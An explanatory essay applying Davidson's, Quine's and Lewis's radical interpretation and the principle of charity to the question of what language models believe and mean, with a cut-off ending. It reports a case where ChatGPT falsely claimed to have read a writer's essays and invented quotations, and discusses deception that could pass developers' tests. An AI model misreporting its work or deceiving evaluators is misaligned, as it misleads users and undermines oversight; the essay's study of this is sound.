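# Working out what an AI system believes and what its words mean

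## What does it take to say what an AI system believes or means?

People often describe AI systems as believing, knowing, meaning or lying. A programmer says a chatbot "thinks" a file is missing, and a safety researcher reports that a model "knows" it is being tested. The question of whether these descriptions are true, and how anyone could find out, belongs to the philosophy of language and mind as much as to AI research. It comes up mostly with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which take in and produce text. An observer who wants to know what such a model believes has its words as evidence, and so has to know what they mean. Philosophers faced the same difficulty with human speakers decades earlier. They called the task of working out a subject's beliefs, desires and meanings from scratch "radical interpretation".

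### Sentence meaning, speaker's meaning and belief

Suppose an engineer pastes an inspection report into a chatbot and asks about a footbridge, and the chatbot writes, "The bridge is safe." We can ask what that sentence means in English, what the chatbot means by it, if anything, and whether the chatbot believes that the bridge is safe. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

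The English sentence has truth conditions, the circumstances in which it would be true. Roughly, it is true if the bridge can carry its usual load without serious risk of failure. English alone does not settle which bridge is meant or what it is safe for, since a bridge that is safe for walkers may not be safe for a lorry. Once the context settles both, the sentence expresses a proposition. A proposition is the content of a sentence or belief, and it can be true or false. Different sentences can express the same proposition, such as "snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006).

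Speaker's meaning is what someone means by uttering a sentence on a particular occasion, and it can differ from what the sentence means. Someone who says "Can you pass the salt?" means that you should pass it, though the sentence is literally a question about whether you can, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* points out. The philosopher Paul Grice explained speaker's meaning in terms of the speaker's intentions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, an oncoming driver flashes her headlights at you at night. She intends you to believe that your lights are off, to recognise that intention, and to hold the belief partly because you recognise it. Causing a belief is not enough. If Jones leaves Smith's handkerchief at a crime scene to make a detective suspect Smith, Jones does not mean by the handkerchief that Smith did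 it.

On Grice's account, the model means that the bridge is safe only if it has intentions about what the engineer will believe and why. The engineer may read the output and come to believe that the bridge is safe even if the model has no such intentions and so means nothing by it.

Philosophers disagree on whether the missing intentions also deprive the sentence of its ordinary meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that they do. In their simplest case, a speaker says "A bat is stuck in the window" with the flying animal in mind, but the thing in the window is a cricket bat. Most people judge that what she said is false, even if every listener took her to be talking about sports equipment. So her intention fixed what her words meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words, since any string of marks could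 be interpreted in endlessly many ways and something has to select one. "Bridge" can also mean a dental fitting, and on their view nothing in the model makes its sentence about the footbridge. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reply that meaning is "a low bar". They argue that when Claude outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the social conventions behind human speech already give the sentence its ordinary meaning, without any mind or intention in the machine. They set aside whether Claude itself means that Madrid is the capital, so even if they are right, we have learned only what the sentence means and nothing yet about the system.

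Believing something is different from saying or asserting it. An actor can say "The bridge is safe" on stage without believing it, and a liar can assert it while believing the opposite. People also never say most of what they believe.

### Belief, desire and credence

To believe a proposition is to regard it as true. Philosophers class belief as a propositional attitude, a relation between a thinker and a proposition. Desire is also a propositional attitude, since to desire that a bridge is safe is to want the proposition that it is safe to be true. If the bridge is unsafe, someone who believes it is safe has made a mistake, but someone who merely wants it to be safe has not.

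Whether an AI system believes a proposition or has it as a goal can matter more than what the proposition is. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes a system that believes a disaster has occurred from one that has the disaster as a goal. A list of the concepts active in a system would not show which proposition it represents, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active in a system that represents the instruction not to kill humans.

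Belief also comes in degrees, called credences, which range from 0 (certainty that a proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). An inspector with a credence of 0.95 that the bridge is safe might walk across it and still refuse to sign the certificate. Decision theorists use a similar number for desire, called utility, which measures how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another.

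A standing belief is one that a thinker has whether or not it is in use. You believed that Paris is the capital of France while you were asleep last night. An active judgment is a thought that occurs at a particular time, as when someone asks you for the capital of France and you think of Paris. Chalmers applies the distinction to neural networks, where standing beliefs would lie in the weights (numbers set during training and fixed afterwards) and active judgments would lie in the numbers the network computes as it processes an input.

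Many philosophers hold that to have beliefs, something must have states that play a certain functional role. *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) describes the usual version of this role: evidence tends to produce the belief, the belief serves as a premise in reasoning, and it disposes its holder to act in ways that would satisfy the holder's desires if the belief were true. Some add that the belief must be a representation stored inside the thinker. Interpretationists deny this, holding that having beliefs and desires consists in being well predicted or explained by an interpretation that attributes them, whatever the internal machinery.

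Consciousness is not among these conditions. Some philosophers hold that real belief requires a conscious mind, and Chalmers proposes avoiding the dispute by using "generalized" attitudes, which are defined by their functional role alone. Even a thermostat then has something like a representation (the room is at 60 degrees) and something like a goal (70 degrees). A researcher can therefore ask whether a model believes, in the functional sense, that the bridge is safe, without assuming that the model is conscious. The rest of this discussion uses "belief" in that sense.

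The functional sense of belief is thin, but a system can fail to meet it. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social science experiments. They gave each model 16 differently worded requests per case, some for a probability and some for a decision. They then checked whether a single hidden number per case, which they read as the model's credence, could predict answers they had held back. For highly capable models, the predictions put the answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Weaker models did much worse. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all these results and still decline to call the hidden number a belief. But the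 sceptic would then be giving up a description that predicts what the model does.

### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple units joined by connections that each have their own weight. As Millière and Buckner (2026) describe in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, the model receives text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention updates the vectors using information from one another. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets the vector for "it" take up information from "class". The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations, which, unlike its weights, change with every input.

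The last step turns the activations into a probability for each token that could come next, given all the tokens so far:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "The bridge is", the model might assign a probability of 0.6 to "safe", 0.1 to "closed" and the rest to thousands of other tokens. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again to choose the next one.

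That 0.6 is the probability of the word "safe", which is different from a credence of 0.6 that the bridge is safe. It would drop if the model shifted some probability to "sound" or "secure", even though those words would say much the same thing about the bridge, and it would probably rise if the preceding text read like a tourist brochure. Millière and Buckner, drawing on work by Keeling and Street, call the step from probabilities of tokens to credences in propositions an intractable "bridging problem".

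Training happens in stages. In pre-training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the network better at predicting the next token in a collection of text, often trillions of words long. The result is a base model, which continues any text in a plausible way. It will produce "The bridge is safe" wherever those words are likely, whether in an engineer's report or a villain's dialogue in a thriller. Developers then fine-tune the base model into an assistant. They train it on examples of good responses to requests, and then on human rankings of its answers, so that it favours answers that people judge helpful, honest and harmless. Many recent models also go through a stage that trains them to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer.

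All this makes it harder to infer a model's beliefs from its outputs. A sentence may appear because the training text supports it, because it suits the kind of document the model is continuing, or because human raters liked similar answers. But a system trained to predict tokens may also be able to do other things. Millière and Buckner call the assumption that it can't the redescription fallacy, because it treats the training objective as a full account of what the system does. Predicting the next word of a bridge inspection report may well require some internal record of the bridge's condition, and we have to study a given model to find out whether it has one.

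A claim about an AI system's beliefs also has to specify what holds them. Smolin and Wilder distinguish the model, which is a set of weights, from an instance, which is the model with a particular context, such as a single conversation. One instance may have read that a cable is cracked while another with the same weights has not. Instances can also come to believe different things without new evidence, because tokens are chosen partly at random. With two of their models, Smolin and Wilder sampled five passages of reasoning about the same case and asked for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the answers was associated with which passage came before. Someone who says what "the model" believes about the footbridge may therefore be describing only one conversation.

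### Evidence from outputs and evidence from inside

Evidence about a model comes from its outputs or from its weights and activations. An investigator studying outputs looks at what the model answers, whether it gives the same answer when the question is reworded, and what it chooses when it has a decision to make. Chalmers calls the study of outputs behavioral interpretability and the study of weights and activations mechanistic interpretability.

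Grammar offers an example that avoids the dispute about belief. Researchers can give a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is". If "are" is more probable, that output is evidence that the model has picked out the plural subject despite the singular noun just before the verb, but a shortcut that happens to work here could produce the same result. To look inside the model, researchers train a probe, a small separate model, to tell from the activations whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the model might not use it. To test whether it does, they also change the information inside the model. Millière and Buckner report a study in which erasing the information about number made the model worse at verb agreement, which is good evidence that the model had been relying on it.

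A model's written reasoning is part of its output, produced token by token like the rest of its text, rather than a view of its internal workings. Chalmers cites experiments in which such reasoning misstated why the model had given its answer.

Internal evidence is far easier to get from an AI system than from a person. No one can record everything a brain does, but a model's developers can read out every activation and rerun the same input as often as they like. They must still work out what those activations represent. If a pattern of activity seems to represent whether a noun is singular or plural, that is easy to check against the text. It is much harder to establish whether a pattern is a belief that the bridge is safe, a supposition for the sake of argument, or a record of what the engineer hopes to hear.

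### Why the attribution matters for safety

Suppose the footbridge is not safe. If the model took it to be safe, then "The bridge is safe" was an honest mistake. If the model took it to be dangerous and wrote the sentence to get the engineer to sign off, it was deception. If it wrote the sentence because the engineer seemed to be hoping for that answer, it was sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. These problems need different remedies. Better information may correct a mistake, but a deceptive model might behave well in the tests its developers use to look for deception.

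Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. Being wrong doesn't count, nor does knowingly saying something false without intending to deceive. They write that an agent without beliefs "can't really mislead". A stick insect fools birds with the shape of its body, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent think. Smith and colleagues doubt that many supposed cases of AI deception are like the poker player's bluff. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably acting on reflex, without trying to make Alice believe anything in particular.

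Honesty depends on belief in the same way, since an honest speaker asserts only what they believe. Smolin and Wilder point out that MASK, a widely used test of lying in language models, rests on the assumption that models have beliefs against which to judge their statements. Sycophancy is a partial exception because researchers can measure it from outputs alone, for instance by checking whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. But they need to refer to belief when they ask whether the objection changed what the model believes or only what it says.

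A developer could count an AI system's false statements without trying to work out what the system believes. Smith and colleagues grant that this might be useful in practice, but the developer could not use it to tell a mistake from a lie.

Stone and Stojnić discuss a 2025 exchange in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays. She grew suspicious of its praise and asked whether it was actually reading them. It replied that it was reading "every word" and quoted lines she had never written. It had not retrieved the essays. The reply was false, given what its words mean in English. Calling it a lie would also require showing that ChatGPT believed it had not read the essays, and the transcript does not show whether it did.

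## Why do beliefs and meanings have to be worked out together?

The transcript of the exchange with Guinzburg didn't settle what ChatGPT believed, but at least ChatGPT was writing in English. Suppose instead that an observer meets a speaker, human or artificial, whose language she doesn't know. She could use the speaker's beliefs to work out what its sentences mean, or the meanings to work out its beliefs, but she starts out knowing neither.

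The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave this problem its best-known form in two essays, "Radical Interpretation" (1973) and "Belief and the Basis of Meaning" (1974). The first opens with a man called Kurt, who says "Es regnet". Davidson asks what a listener could know that would enable her to interpret Kurt's words, and how she could come to know it (Eelink, 2014, *Davidson on belief, truth, and the sceptic*). A German speaker would know that Kurt said it was raining, but Davidson's interpreter knows no German and nothing about Kurt's mind.

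An interpreter may guess a few of Kurt's simple beliefs from what he does. If he puts up an umbrella, he probably thinks it is raining. But watching him with his umbrella won't show her that he expects the rain to stop by Thursday, or that he thinks it is good for the barley. To learn such detailed beliefs, she has to understand what he says. Davidson therefore argues in the second essay that her theory must give the meanings of Kurt's utterances and specify some of his beliefs at the same time.

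### Quine's field linguist

Davidson took the set-up from his mentor, W. V. Quine. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language is unrelated to any she knows. She has no dictionary or bilingual guide, so she must work from what the people say and what is happening around them when they say it. Quine called this task radical translation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives a version in which a rabbit scurries past and a speaker says "Gavagai!" The linguist reasons that she would be inclined to say "Lo, a rabbit!" in his position, so she tentatively adopts that as her translation.

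The guess is sensible, but it assumes that the man noticed the rabbit and believed it was a rabbit. If he mistook it for a young deer, "Gavagai!" may mean "Lo, a deer!" If he thinks the spirits of the dead take the form of rabbits, it may mean "Lo, a spirit!"

Quine described the difficulty without referring to beliefs. He was a behaviourist who avoided psychological vocabulary, and he described the linguist's evidence as dispositions to speak in response to sensory stimulation (Ludwig 2011, *Donald Davidson*). Davidson brought beliefs back in because he thought that understanding someone's words was part of making sense of that person as a rational agent.

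He also changed what the investigator is trying to produce. Quine's linguist writes a manual that pairs foreign sentences with sentences of her own, and a person could own such a manual for two languages and understand neither. Davidson's interpreter states the conditions under which each sentence is true:

"Gavagai!" is true when spoken by x at time t if and only if a rabbit is visible to x at t.

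Philosophers call this a T-sentence, and the form comes from the logician Alfred Tarski. Since a language has infinitely many sentences, Davidson wanted a finite set of rules about words and grammar that would imply a T-sentence for each one.

### Holding a sentence true

To test such a theory, the interpreter needs evidence that she can gather before she understands anything the speaker says. Davidson proposed using the speaker's attitude of holding a sentence true, which an observer can detect without knowing what the sentence means. If a Hungarian reads a line in the newspaper and nods firmly, you can tell that she accepts it even if you can't read Hungarian.

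A nod can show that a speaker accepts a sentence, but not why. Kurt holds "Es regnet" true because the sentence means that it is raining and he believes that it is raining. Davidson called holding true a "vector of two forces". A boat's movement past the bank similarly depends on both the engine and the current. Someone on the bank who sees only the movement can't tell how much each contributes, but she could calculate either one if she knew the other.

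David Lewis posed a larger version of the problem in *Radical Interpretation* (1974). According to Stalnaker's *Lewis on Intentionality*, this version began as a response to Davidson. Lewis asks us to imagine getting to know a man called Karl from scratch. We have "the facts about Karl as a physical system" and must "solve for the rest": Karl's beliefs and desires as expressed in our language, the same beliefs and desires as expressed in his, and the truth conditions of his sentences.

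Lewis uses a sentence of Pig Latin to show that the first two parts are distinct, though they may look the same. We could discover that Karl accepts "ownsnay isyay itewhay" and that he believes snow is white, without realising that the sentence expresses the belief. Davidson's interpreter starts out knowing which sentences Karl accepts, and she has to work out both what he believes, in her terms, and what the sentences mean.

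### Four lamps

We can learn little about a system's beliefs or the meanings of its words just from which sentences it accepts. In an invented example, four lamps stand in a row, numbered from left to right. Lamps 1 and 2 are green, and lamps 3 and 4 are blue. A system with a camera accepts the sentence "Lamp k is glim" for lamps 1 and 2 and rejects it for lamps 3 and 4. We assume for now that the system is sincere, so it accepts the sentence when it believes the lamp is glim and rejects it when it believes the lamp is not.

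The extension of "glim" is the set of things the word is true of. Each of the four lamps is either in that set or not, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible extensions.

If "glim" means green, its extension is lamps 1 and 2, and all four of the system's beliefs are true. If "glim" means blue, its extension is lamps 3 and 4. The system then believes that the green lamps are blue and that the blue lamps are not, so all four beliefs are false. But this meaning fits the sentences we saw the system accept and reject just as well. If "glim" means odd-numbered, the system is right about lamps 1 and 4 and wrong about lamps 2 and 3.

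The same adjustment works for every extension. If an extension disagrees with the system's answer about a lamp, we attribute to the system a false belief about that lamp. So the number of extensions that require d false beliefs is the number of ways to choose d of the four lamps, 4! / (d! (4 − d)!).

| False beliefs | Number of extensions | An example of what "glim" could mean | Lamps the system is then wrong about |
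|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | green (lamps 1, 2) | none |
| 1 | 4 | to the left of lamp 4 (lamps 1, 2, 3) | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | odd-numbered (lamps 1, 3) | 2, 3 |
| 3 | 4 | last in the row (lamp 4) | 1, 2, 4 |
| 4 | 1 | blue (lamps 3, 4) | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

The answers rule out none of the sixteen extensions. More answers of the same kind don't help, because adding a fifth lamp would raise the number of extensions to 32, and all of them would also fit the answers.

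Most people will think "green" is obviously right. They are applying a simple form of the principle of charity, which favours interpretations that make the subject largely correct. That may well be a good rule, but the observer adds it to the evidence, and it can mislead her. Suppose the system learned "glim" as a word for blue, and its camera later developed a fault that swaps the two colours. The system would then give exactly the answers we observed, and the last row of the table would describe it correctly.

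Even the right extension would not give us the meaning. Lamps 1 and 2 are the green ones, but they are also the ones numbered below 3. If someone brought in a green lamp 5, only the first description would apply to it.

### The third unknown

So far we have assumed that the system is sincere. An observer of a real speaker cannot assume this, because what people say depends on what they want as well as what they believe. As Eelink explains, Davidson treats behaviour in general, including speech, as the product of beliefs and desires, neither of which anyone can observe directly. Kurt may say "Es regnet" to warn a guest who is about to leave without a coat. He may also say it under a clear sky, with the same meaning, because he enjoys the guest's company and wants her to stay.

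Perhaps "glim" means blue, the camera works perfectly, and the system wants to mislead us. It would then accept "Lamp k is glim" for the two green lamps and reject it for the two blue ones, as it did. Three explanations now fit the same four answers: the system is sincere and uses "glim" for green, it is sincere but uses "glim" for blue and has every colour wrong, or it is lying, and it uses "glim" for blue and has every colour right.

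We can now combine any of the 16 extensions with any of the 16 sets of lamps that the system might take to be glim. For each combination, exactly one pattern of honest and dishonest answers produces what we saw, so there are 16 × 16 = 256 interpretations instead of 16. Many of them are bizarre, since a system that lies only about lamp 2 would need some reason to do so. But dismissing them as bizarre assumes something about what the system wants.

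Davidson's interpreter starts out knowing which sentences a speaker holds true, but the difficulty arises here too. An observer hears utterances, and an utterance is evidence that the speaker holds the sentence true only if the speaker is sincere. Ludwig notes that Davidson takes this knowledge for granted, on the assumption that the interpreter could work it out from more basic behaviour.

Lewis deals with sincerity explicitly. He proposes that the sentences Karl could be brought to utter normally express things he strongly believes, unless he has some special reason for deception or secrecy. To tell whether Karl has such a reason, we need to know something about his beliefs and desires, which are what we hoped to learn from his sentences. Lewis describes how someone following Davidson's approach could proceed by successive approximation:

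1. Make a tentative guess at Karl's beliefs and desires.
2. Use the guess to set aside the cases in which he would have reason to deceive, and treat what he is disposed to say in the other cases as sentences he holds true.
3. Interpret those sentences, revising the guess about his beliefs along the way.
4. Revise the guess about his desires so that it makes sense of all his behaviour, including what he does without speaking.
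5. Check whether the revised picture would have changed what was set aside at step 2. If it would, go back to step 2.

Lewis hoped that this would settle after a few rounds, but he doubted that the method was adequate, because he thought it relied too heavily on language as evidence of belief and too little on everything else that people do. The lamp example supports his doubt. If we start by guessing that the system is honest, we conclude that "glim" means green and that the system wants to inform us. If we start by guessing that it is a liar, we conclude that "glim" means blue and that it wants to mislead us. Nothing in the four answers would make us revise either conclusion. To choose between them, we would have to see the system do something else, such as act in a situation where it stood to gain from our mistakes.

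### Why testing one sentence at a time does not help

The interpreter can't test her T-sentence for "Es regnet" on its own, just by noting the weather each time Kurt accepts the sentence. Suppose he accepts it on a dry morning. The sentence might also cover heavy mist, or Kurt might have mistaken the sound of a lawn sprinkler for rain, or he might have been joking. To choose between these explanations, she has to look at what he says about mist and sprinklers and how he behaves when he jokes, and all of that needs interpreting too. Interpretation is therefore holistic, meaning that she tests a theory of the whole language, together with an account of Kurt's beliefs, against the evidence.

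The same problem arises if the lamp system can talk about more things. Suppose it accepts "Grass is glim". This seems to be good evidence that "glim" means green, but "glim" could still mean blue if "grass" is the system's word for the sky, or if the system believes that grass is blue. We can also ask about the sky, the sea and cucumbers. Each answer rules out some combinations of meanings and beliefs, but each new sentence also brings in words and beliefs that we haven't yet identified.

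The connections between sentences do reveal some errors that no single sentence would. For example, it is true that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green, because snow is white and grass is green. But this doesn't explain what the German sentence means. A theory that reached this claim by translating "Schnee" as "grass" would fail as soon as a German speaker pointed at snow and said "Das ist Schnee!"

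Davidson hoped at first that checks like this would be enough, so that any theory with true T-sentences for the whole language would also give the right meanings. Ludwig describes a counterexample that Foster and Loar raised in 1976. Suppose a theory says that the French word "dort" is true of a person if and only if that person is sleeping and the earth moves. Because the earth always moves, the theory will never assign a sentence the wrong truth value. But "Marie dort" means only that Marie is sleeping. In response, Davidson looked for further constraints in how an interpreter would have to gather and use her evidence.

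According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, the philosopher Michael Dummett objected that holism makes language impossible to learn, because a learner would have to grasp a whole language at once, while people actually learn it bit by bit. The objection has less force against holism about evidence. An interpreter can begin with a rough guess about a few sentences, use it to interpret others, and then go back and correct it, as long as she stays willing to revise any of her early conclusions.

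### Unknown meanings or no fact about meaning

The observer may be left with sixteen interpretations of "glim" only because four answers are too few to reveal what the word means and what the system believes. Philosophers call this underdetermination, and it assumes that the word has a definite meaning and the system has definite beliefs. A more radical possibility, which they call indeterminacy, is that no fact makes one interpretation right and the others wrong.

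In the lamp example, the natural explanation is ignorance, since we haven't tested the camera or found out how the system learned the word. Indeterminacy is a serious possibility only if rival interpretations would fit all the evidence there could be, and philosophers disagree about what that evidence includes. Quine and Davidson limited it to what an observer could in principle learn from a speaker's behaviour and surroundings. Quine's reason was that people learn language from one another in this way, so nothing hidden from other people could be part of what words mean. On that view, if two interpretations fit all the behaviour equally well, no further fact makes one right and the other wrong. Ludwig replies that the interpreter herself takes the rival theories to differ about what the speaker means, so a tie suggests at first sight that behaviour is not all the evidence there is.

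Lewis allows far more evidence. His physical facts about Karl cover every part of Karl's body, however small, along with its history and how its states depend on one another. He is asking "how do the facts determine these facts?" rather than how anyone could find out what Karl believes. He assumes that two physically identical Karls could not differ in what they believed or meant. So for him, beliefs and meanings are indeterminate only if the complete physical facts don't settle them. A language model's activations are among the physical facts about it, so they might still distinguish between two interpretations that fit everything the model says.

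## How does the principle of charity separate belief from meaning?

Davidson's interpreter assumes that a speaker is largely consistent and largely right, which is the principle of charity. If she supposes that Kurt is usually right about the weather around him, she can treat the conditions in which he accepts "Es regnet" as the conditions in which the sentence is true. She can then work out what he means without first finding out what he believes about the rain.

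The philosopher N. L. Wilson named the principle of charity in 1959 while working on a narrower problem, how to decide what a name refers to. In his example, recounted in Siantonas (2023), a man called Charles says five things about "Caesar": that he conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, died on the Ides of March, was addicted to a Latin construction called the ablative absolute, and married Boudica. One man fits the first four descriptions and another fits the last. Wilson chose the man who made the most of Charles's statements true, so "Caesar" refers to Julius Caesar and Charles is wrong about the marriage. But Wilson assumed that we already understand "conquered", "Gaul" and every other word Charles uses. Davidson needed a form of charity that an interpreter could apply to a whole language she did not understand.

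### Davidson's procedure

The interpreter starts by recording which sentences a speaker holds true, and when and where. For example, she might record that Kurt holds "Es regnet" true at noon on Saturday, and that it is raining near him then. She has to judge from his behaviour whether he holds a sentence true. Siantonas suggests that a speaker may have been joking if the listeners laugh, and that he probably accepts a sentence if he angrily repeats it when challenged.

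She then looks for logical structure. If adding a certain word to a sentence always turns Kurt's acceptance into rejection and his rejection into acceptance, she will translate that word as "not". If he accepts two sentences joined by some other word only when he accepts each of them separately, she will translate the joining word as "and". Quine had proposed tests like these, which assume that Kurt does not routinely contradict himself. She could translate his "nicht" as "certainly" instead, but then he would accept that it is raining while denying that it is certainly raining, and he would do this with every sentence. Quine thought a mistranslation was far more likely than silliness on that scale. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the name "principle of coherence" for this part of charity, the interpreter's assumption that the speaker reasons according to the laws of logic.

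Next come sentences that are true at some times and places and false at others, such as "Es regnet". The interpreter notes what is going on when Kurt accepts the sentence and when he rejects it, and she arrives at a generalisation:

Kurt holds "Es regnet" true at time t if and only if it is raining near Kurt at t.

So far she has only described Kurt's behaviour. If she also assumes that Kurt is mostly right about such things, she can infer something about the sentence:

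"Es regnet" is true when spoken by Kurt at time t if and only if it is raining near Kurt at t.

This step depends on an assumption called the principle of correspondence, which is the other part of charity. The principle applies most strongly to sentences about things the speaker and the interpreter can both see, such as rain or a rabbit. A reasonable speaker can go wrong in more ways about things that are more remote.

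Bennett (1985), in *Critical notice of Davidson's Inquiries into Truth and Interpretation*, argues that sentences that are true at some times and false at others deserve even more weight than Davidson gave them. "It rains somewhere at some time" is always true, so an interpreter who knew only that it was true could match it with any other truth, such as that diamonds are harder than glass. "It is raining here now" is much harder to mismatch, because she has to match it with something that is true when it is raining there and false when it is not.

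Finally, the interpreter turns to sentences that Kurt accepts whatever is happening around him, such as "Schnee ist weiss". Observing the weather won't help with these, but they share words with sentences she has already interpreted. This is where she needs a theory of the kind Tarski devised, which consists of statements about words and rules for combining them. A tiny part of one for German might contain the following:

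- "Schnee" refers to snow.
- A thing satisfies "ist weiss" if and only if it is white.
- A sentence made of a name and a predicate is true if and only if the thing the name refers to satisfies the predicate.
- Two sentences joined by "und" make a true sentence if and only if both are true.

"Satisfies" is Tarski's word for the relation between a thing and a predicate that is true of it. The first three statements imply that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. The fourth can apply repeatedly, since a sentence containing "und" can itself be joined to another sentence. This lets a finite theory give truth conditions for infinitely many sentences, including ones Kurt has never uttered.

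### The lamps in clear air

We can try this on the four lamps, of which 1 and 2 are green and 3 and 4 are blue. Suppose the system also has a word, "nop", that it can put in front of a sentence. It accepts "Nop lamp 3 is glim" and "Nop lamp 4 is glim", and it rejects "Nop lamp 1 is glim" and "Nop lamp 2 is glim". The interpreter translates "nop" as "not".

Coherence also rules out some meanings for "glim". If the word meant "last in the row", the system would believe that lamps 1 and 2 were both last, which is impossible. But it does not rule out "blue", because a system that took every green lamp for blue and every blue lamp for green would be wrong about all of them without contradicting itself.

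Correspondence counts against "blue", because the system would then be wrong about four lamps in plain view. It leaves both "green" and "numbered below 3", since either would make all four answers true. To choose between them, the interpreter can change something. If she turns lamp 3 green and the system begins to accept "Lamp 3 is glim", its answers are following the colour and not the number. She can then write down a truth condition:

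"Lamp k is glim" is true at time t if and only if lamp k is green at t.

She assumes that the system sees the lamps correctly until she has a reason to think otherwise. She has not ruled out a camera fault that swaps the two colours.

### A lamp in fog

The next morning lamp 3 is blue again and a patch of fog surrounds lamp 2. Lamp 2 is still green, but the system now rejects "Lamp 2 is glim". It answers as before about the other three. We now have eight answers, four from the original test in clear air and four from this morning, and can count how many would be true on different interpretations.

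| What "glim" could mean | True answers in clear air | True answers this morning | What the system has got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| green and not in fog | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | nothing |
| green | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | the colour of a lamp in fog |
| numbered below 3 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | whether 2 is below 3 |
| blue | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | the colour of a lamp, seven times |

The obvious explanation of the system's answers is that "glim" means "green" and the system couldn't see lamp 2 properly. But if the interpreter only maximises the number of true answers, she has to conclude that "glim" means "green and not in fog", which hardly anyone would accept.

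The principle of humanity, which the philosopher Richard Grandy proposed in 1973, gives the obvious answer. Under this principle, the interpreter attributes the beliefs that she would have in the subject's circumstances, including mistaken ones. If she had only the camera's picture to go on, she would see a grey blur where lamp 2 should be, and she might well deny that it was green. The principle also separates "green" from "numbered below 3", which have the same score. Fog could explain a mistake about a lamp's colour but not about its number, because the system has just received the number in the question.

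Siantonas describes Grandy's example against maximising truth. Paul arrives at a party, looks at a man drinking a martini, and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man is not a philosopher, but there is a philosopher drinking a martini in the garden, out of sight. We could make Paul's sentence true by taking him to be talking about the man in the garden, but Paul doesn't know that man exists. In Paul's place, we would have no beliefs about someone we had never seen or heard of, but we might easily mistake the man in front of us for a philosopher.

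Grandy's reason for the rule was that we interpret people largely to predict what they will do, and our best model for that is ourselves. In the lamp example, an interpreter who thinks "glim" means green, and who knows what cameras are bad at, can predict that the system will also make mistakes in smoke, at dusk and with a dirty lens. If she instead insists on making every answer true, she will have to add an exception to the meaning of "glim" for each of these conditions.

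Maximising truth is easier to defend if the interpreter does more than count true answers. Jackman (2003), in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, considers a pedestrian who feels drips from air conditioners and says, "It is raining." To make that one sentence true, an interpreter would have to take "rain" to include the drips. Jackman replies that charity applies to everything the speaker is committed to, and that one commitment outweighs another if the speaker would keep it and give up the other on learning that they could not both be true.

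Suppose the system also accepts "A glim lamp stays glim when fog comes in." That sentence is true if "glim" means green and false if it means "green and not in fog", so each interpretation now makes eight of the nine answers true. To break the tie, the interpreter can clear the fog, show the system that lamp 2 was green all along, and see which of its answers it takes back. If it withdraws what it said about lamp 2, "glim" means green. Davidson (2001), in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, recommends a similar test for a speaker who says "ratón" on seeing a clever mechanical mouse. The interpreter can show him the mechanism and find out whether he still wants to use the word.

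An interpreter can reach the right answer by maximising truth if there are enough other sentences to consider and a way to weigh them, but one who follows the principle of humanity can reach it from eight answers and some knowledge of fog.

Davidson's position was somewhere between the two. In "Radical Interpretation" he wrote of interpreting speakers so that they are right as often as possible, but he added that once a theory begins to take shape, the interpreter should accept "intelligible error". He later remarked that there was "no useful way to count beliefs". He still gave truth great weight. In "Thought and Talk" he doubted that anyone had ever really believed that the earth was flat, because someone so badly mistaken might not be thinking about the earth at all. Siantonas objects that Aristotle was arguing against real people who held this view, and that the view was not unreasonable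 before there was good evidence against it, such as the different stars that travellers see from distant places. Siantonas concludes that charity should aim to find people believing well, given their situation, without requiring their beliefs to be true. Two recent proposals also take this approach. Robert Williams favours the interpretation that makes a person's actions most rational in light of their experience, and Timothy Williamson favours the one on which the person knows the most.

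### Lewis's constraints

Lewis allowed for understandable error from the start. In his version of charity, Karl's beliefs are roughly those his interpreters would reach by applying their own method of reasoning to his evidence. Karl and his interpreters also share some basic values, which lead to different desires when combined with different beliefs. The match is only approximate because upbringing also affects reasoning and values. Karl may never have learned to avoid hasty generalisations, or he may have learned to like raw eel.

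Charity is one of six constraints that Lewis places on an interpretation. The others are:

- **Rationalization.** Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does.
- **Truthfulness.** The meanings we assign should fit a convention of using the language truthfully. If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, Karl should want to avoid saying it when there is no lion, he should believe there is a lion when he hears it, and he should expect the same of the people he talks to.
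- **Generativity.** A finite set of rules, preferably simple ones, should generate the truth conditions of all his sentences.
- **Manifestation.** Karl's speech should normally be sincere.
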